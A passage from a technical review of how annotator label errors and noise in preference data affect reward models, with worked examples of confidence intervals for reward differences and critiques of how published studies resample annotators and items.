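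They conclude that a human label shouldn't automatically be treated as correct when a person and a model disagree. That seems right for classifying a text by a written rule, where both can be wrong. But similar agreement rates can't rule out a misreading that people and models share, especially since the models learned from human writing. The conclusion also doesn't apply to claims about what people prefer, because an AI judge that disagrees with a representative sample of people about their preferences is wrong.

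## How label error reaches the reward model and claims about values

Label error would matter little if training removed it, and reward models often rank responses well even when trained on poor labels. Researchers test how much label error affects a reward model by reversing a known share of the labels, training a model on the altered set, and comparing it with one trained on the original labels.

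### Deliberate flips

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, needed labels they could treat as correct, so they took them from a reward model with 11 billion parameters. A smaller language model wrote pairs of summaries and pairs of chat replies, and the reward model's scores determined which response in each pair was labelled as better. The researchers corrupted a chosen share of these labels, then trained the small model on them with direct preference optimisation. They counted how often the reward model scored the small model's responses after training above those from before.

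When fewer than 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45 per cent but did harm at 50 per cent, where the labels contain no information. The experiment treated the large reward model's judgements as correct, including any bias it had learned from its own annotators, such as favouring long answers.

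Gao and colleagues flipped labels at random, added random error to the scores, or drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model, and the choice made little difference. Bradley–Terry noise need not involve any mistakes. Judging by the settings they report, Bradley–Terry labels based on the unaltered scores would contradict those scores on a little over 20 per cent of the summary pairs and nearly 30 per cent of the chat pairs. Some of what researchers call noise may therefore be ordinary inconsistency on close pairs.

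Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance holds until 30 to 40 per cent of labels are flipped. At 30 per cent, the models kept between 79 and 95 per cent of their best accuracy on held-out pairs. Guessing gets half the pairs right, so these figures make the models look more robust than they are. A model that falls from 70 to 63 per cent accuracy keeps 90 per cent of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

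As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the models also became less confident, and the probability they assigned to the preferred response moved towards 0.5 on every dataset. This improved probability calibration. On UltraFeedback, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.183 with no flips to 0.086 with 30 per cent of labels flipped, so a developer who judged label quality by calibration would have chosen the corrupted labels. The gap probably fell because the original model was overconfident and the flips happened to lower its probabilities.

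### Flips that follow a pattern

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random label flips with flips that depend on length to test their training method, Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO). At each step, GAPO first makes a small trial change to the model's weights in the direction that most reduces the average lead of preferred responses over rejected ones. Pairs whose lead shrinks most then count less in the real update, on the theory that mislabelled pairs tend to have fragile leads.

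The main comparison used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and Anthropic's dialogue labels. The alternatives were ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Dr.DPO, a variant designed to resist noisy labels. In the length-dependent condition, the researchers selectively flipped labels so that the data favoured shorter responses. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which the trained model ranked the preferred response higher.

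| Labels flipped | DPO, random | Dr.DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr.DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

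GAPO lost 1.9 points with 20 per cent of labels flipped at random, and 8.5 points with the same share flipped by length. Dr.DPO lost 2.0 and 17.0 points, and the larger loss left it slightly worse than guessing. So the finding by Gao and colleagues that the type of noise hardly matters doesn't extend to errors that follow a visible feature of the responses. None of the three types of noise they tried followed such a feature.

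The table is weaker evidence for GAPO. DPO scored lower with 10 per cent length-dependent flips than with 20 or 30, so single results can evidently be off by a few points. Under random flips, GAPO never beat Dr.DPO by more than one point. It also led DPO by 3.5 points before any labels were flipped. In a separate check with 20 per cent random flips, GAPO gave flipped pairs 16.9 per cent less weight on average than the others, which lowers the effective flip rate only from 20 to about 17 per cent. Among the fifth of pairs that GAPO gave the least weight, 70 per cent had correct labels.

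Label errors may harm a model's behaviour more than its ranking accuracy. Cho and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B, a larger open model, on UltraFeedback with 20 per cent of the labels flipped at random. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of how well models follow instructions, the flips lowered the model's length-adjusted win rate from 35.7 to 27.8 per cent with GAPO, and from 32.1 to 25.1 per cent with SimPO, a simpler method that GAPO builds on. The model, data and measure all differ from those in the Pythia test, so it is uncertain how much more the errors harm behaviour than ranking accuracy.

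### Why the ranking outlasts the scores

Ranking accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Random flips at a rate e below 0.5 shrink the measured preference but don't reverse it. They lower accuracy only because sampling error can more easily reverse a smaller difference. On a close pair, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to be as sure of the order as with clean labels. The multiple is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20 per cent, 6.3 at 30 per cent, 25 at 40 per cent and 100 at 45 per cent. At a 40 per cent flip rate, 100,000 labels therefore rank close pairs about as reliably as 4,000 clean ones.

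Losing that much information reduces accuracy only a little at first, because accuracy rises slowly with the amount of data. Shen and colleagues quote an estimate from OpenAI's summarisation project that accuracy rises 1.1 points each time the data doubles. At that rate, random flips of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent should lower accuracy by about 0.7, 1.6, 2.9 and 5.1 points. GAPO's accuracy fell by 1.2, 1.9, 4.0 and 7.0 points, which is somewhat more at each level but follows the same accelerating pattern. The same arithmetic would explain why Gao and colleagues saw performance collapse above 40 per cent.

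Label errors that follow a pattern can reverse which response the reward model scores higher. Suppose 75 per cent of people prefer the longer response in some pair, and 40 per cent of labels favouring longer responses are flipped, but none favouring shorter ones. The recorded share for the longer response is then 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, and its fitted score lead over the shorter response changes from 1.10 to −0.20. If longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often across the dataset before the flips, only 20 per cent of its labels are wrong. Collecting more labels with the same error pattern would make the developer more certain of the reversed order.

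A developer who only needs to pick the better of two responses can use shrunken scores if they rank the responses correctly. Anyone who states how strong a preference is, or weighs one quality against another, also needs the differences between scores to be accurate.

### An interval for a reward difference

In ordinary data nobody knows which labels are wrong, so a developer has to estimate the uncertainty from the labels themselves. The simplest case keeps a language model's internal features fixed and fits only the final layer. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features, and fitting the Bradley–Terry model becomes a logistic regression on z, the list of feature differences between the two responses. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the information that one label adds about the weights is

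p(1 − p) z zᵀ

In this expression, p is the probability of preferring the first response, and z zᵀ is the matrix of products of every pair of entries in z. A label is most informative when the responses differ a lot in their features and the outcome is hard to predict. Adding up the information from all the labels and inverting the sum gives V, the covariance matrix of the fitted weights. For a new pair with feature differences d, the standard error of the reward difference is √(dᵀVd).

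Suppose the only feature is conciseness, and exactly one response in each pair is concise, so z is always 1. The developer has 416 labels, and about 60 per cent favour the concise response, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.40. Each label adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 units of information, so the total is about 100, the variance is 1/100 and the standard error is 0.10.

This calculation treats the labels as independent. Suppose eight annotators each labelled 52 pairs. With independent labels, each annotator would choose the concise response about 31 times, give or take 3.5. If the annotators' counts instead typically differ from 31 by 9, the developer can square each difference, add the squares and divide by the square of the total information. This gives a variance of 8 × 9² / 100² = 0.065 and a standard error of 0.25.

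| Treatment of the labels | Standard error | 95% interval, reward difference | 95% interval, preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.64 |
| Grouped by annotator | 0.25 | −0.09 to 0.89 | 0.48 to 0.71 |

Both rows use the same labels and give the same estimate, but the second interval includes an even split. That interval is still a little too narrow, because the usual multiplier of 1.96 is meant for a standard error that is known precisely. With only eight annotators, a multiplier of 2.36 is more suitable and widens the interval to 0.45–0.73.

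Resampling is often easier for larger reward models. The analyst draws eight times at random from the eight annotators, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. She keeps all the labels of each annotator drawn, refits the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95 per cent of the results.

### What published intervals resample

Whether a result looks significant can depend on what is resampled. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a model trained to reason at length and one from a model without that training. The researchers calculated a preference share for each of six questions in each of three match-ups between models, 18 in all. Of the 18 intervals, 10 excluded an even split when the researchers resampled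 story pairs, but only 5 did when they resampled annotators. A mixed-effects model that included variation between pairs and between annotators also gave 5.

In one match-up, the students preferred GPT-5's story to GPT-4o's in 60 per cent of 140 choices. Treating those choices as independent gives an interval of about 52 to 68 per cent, while the mixed model gives 43 to 78 per cent. Resampling only the pairs would have made the result look almost certain, with GPT-5 ahead in at least 99.9 per cent of resamples. Individual students chose the reasoning model's story between 37 and 80 per cent of the time.

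Other recent evaluations resample different units. *WorldJen* (2026) ranks six video-generating models from 2,696 votes by seven annotators and resamples individual votes, so its intervals don't account for how seven other people might have voted. *Video2World* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry model to 243 judgements by three annotators and resamples the source videos. It correctly states that its intervals apply only to this group of annotators.

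Pairs that share a prompt aren't independent, though the effect can be modest. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks language models by the research ideas they propose, and the six pairs in each set share the same background literature. Resampling whole sets instead of single pairs widened the uncertainty intervals by 11 to 27 per cent and didn't change the most common ranking.

A claim about new people and new prompts needs to allow for variation in both. Pandita and colleagues draw new samples of items and annotators in every repetition. For datasets where a group of annotators labelled the same batch, they draw batches first, then items and annotators within each batch.

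### Annotators of unequal reliability

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, December 2025) estimates rewards, annotators' reliability and the uncertainty of both together. It uses the Bradley–Terry model with a reliability parameter, which it calculates as a weighted sum of the annotator's recorded characteristics, such as age, education and experience with chatbots. The method fixes one of these weights in advance, because labels alone can't separate reliability from the size of the rewards. The fitting algorithm alternately improves the reward weights and the reliability weights. Because reliability is also unknown, the covariance of the reward weights includes an adjustment that generally widens the intervals.

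The guarantees hold only if the rewards are a weighted sum of known features, the starting point is close enough to the truth, the sample is large, and the observations are independent. In simulations that met these conditions, with three reward weights and two reliability weights, 95 per cent intervals for rewards contained the true value 92 to 94 per cent of the time with 200 labels and about 95 per cent with 600.

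The test on real data was larger and met the conditions less well. Liu, Lu and Sun converted PRISM's scores for opening replies into 42,306 pairs and described each response with 2,048 features from a small language model. They estimated that being aged 55 to 64 had an effect on reliability of 0.283, with an interval of 0.277 to 0.289. That interval is implausibly narrow, because PRISM had only 1,500 participants, about 28 pairs each, and a participant's age is the same in every pair. A participant who scored four replies also produced up to six pairs from those four scores. If each person's pairs together carried no more information than a single pair, the intervals would be about five times as wide. The age effect would still be distinguishable from zero, but the reported effect of fluent English (0.009) would not.

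Their interval for a reward difference, by contrast, is probably too wide. They add the variances of the two rewards, on the grounds that the answers come from different language models. But the uncertainty comes from the fitted weights, and the same weights score both answers, so an error that raises one reward will often raise the other. The formula with dᵀVd accounts for this correlation. In their examples the standard error of the difference is 0.59. If the errors in the two rewards had equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, it would be 0.19.

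One of these examples is a request for a Bloody Mary recipe. The interval for the reward difference runs from 0.38 to 2.71, so the first answer is significantly better according to the method. That answer uses tequila instead of vodka, though the other is vague and drifts into unrelated messages. The interval describes only how precisely the labels determine the learned reward, so the reward may still favor an incorrect recipe.

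The method also assumes that all annotators share one reward and differ only in how reliably they follow it, so someone with unusual tastes would look unreliable. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) instead gives each person a separate set of scores, and derives intervals for one individual's preferences as well as for the average. It needs few comparisons per person because it assumes that a small number of underlying features explains everyone's scores. But its theory covers a fixed list of items, whereas a language model can always write a new response.

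### From annotators' choices to a model's values

A developer might draw three conclusions from the 416 labels on conciseness. Each is stronger than the one before and adds sources of uncertainty.

| Claim | Uncertainty it adds | What intervals commonly omit |
|---|---|---|
| These annotators preferred concise answers | Slips and unstable choices, and the choice of pairs | Variation when the same person labels the same pair again |
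| The target population prefers concise answers | The choice of annotators, vendor and instructions, and biases they share | Differences between annotators, and between annotators and users |
| The trained model values concise answers | Fitting, optimisation, variation between training runs, and behaviour in new situations | Nearly everything after the reward model |

If the first claim is only about the recorded choices, it needs no interval, because 60 per cent is a count of those choices. If it is about how these eight people would judge similar pairs, the standard error of 0.10 is roughly right.

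For the second claim, the standard error of 0.25 is a minimum, because it was calculated as if the eight annotators were a random sample of the population. In the earlier uncertainty budget, the effect of vendor and instructions was 2.5 percentage points and the gap between annotators and users was 2.3. Near a 60 per cent share, each corresponds to about 0.10 on the reward scale. Including them raises the standard error to 0.29 and widens the interval for the preference probability to 0.46–0.72.

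Training can magnify this uncertainty. In the idealised training used to analyse sycophancy, the odds of a concise answer are multiplied by e^(t × reward difference), where t is larger when training is stronger. Suppose the starting model gives concise answers half the time and t is 4. A reward difference of 0.40 raises the share of concise answers to 83 per cent. At the ends of the population interval, −0.16 and 0.96, the share would be 34 and 98 per cent. The labels are therefore compatible with a population whose preferences would have trained the model towards longer answers.

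The developer can precisely measure how often the trained model gives concise answers by running it on a thousand prompts, but this doesn't show that the model learned conciseness from a preference in the population. The starting model may already have favoured concise answers, so the developer needs to test it too. Results also vary when training is repeated on the same labels. Across three runs that differed only in their random seed, Cho and colleagues report win rates for Mistral-7B of 33.9 to 35.3 per cent with GAPO and 30.4 to 33.0 per cent with SimPO. Saying that a model *values* conciseness also implies that it favours concise answers across situations, including on prompts unlike those in the labels. Counting concise answers to familiar prompts doesn't test this.

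Optimisation also tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. If 100 responses are equally good and their estimated rewards have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.25, the highest estimate will be about 0.63 too high on average. An ordinary interval is calculated for a response chosen in advance, so it doesn't allow for this selection. Liu, Lu and Sun suggest choosing the response with the highest lower limit instead of the highest estimate. This did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, mostly by small margins, but another reward model judged the responses, and it could share some of the same errors.

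Liu and colleagues, in their survey, describe carrying uncertainty through optimisation as a largely open problem. A direct approach would be to resample the annotators, train a new reward model and a new language model on each resample, and measure how the behaviour varies. Doing this with twenty full training runs would be expensive, but a developer could use a small model to see which behaviours depend heavily on who supplied the labels. Resampling would not reveal a bias that all the annotators share.
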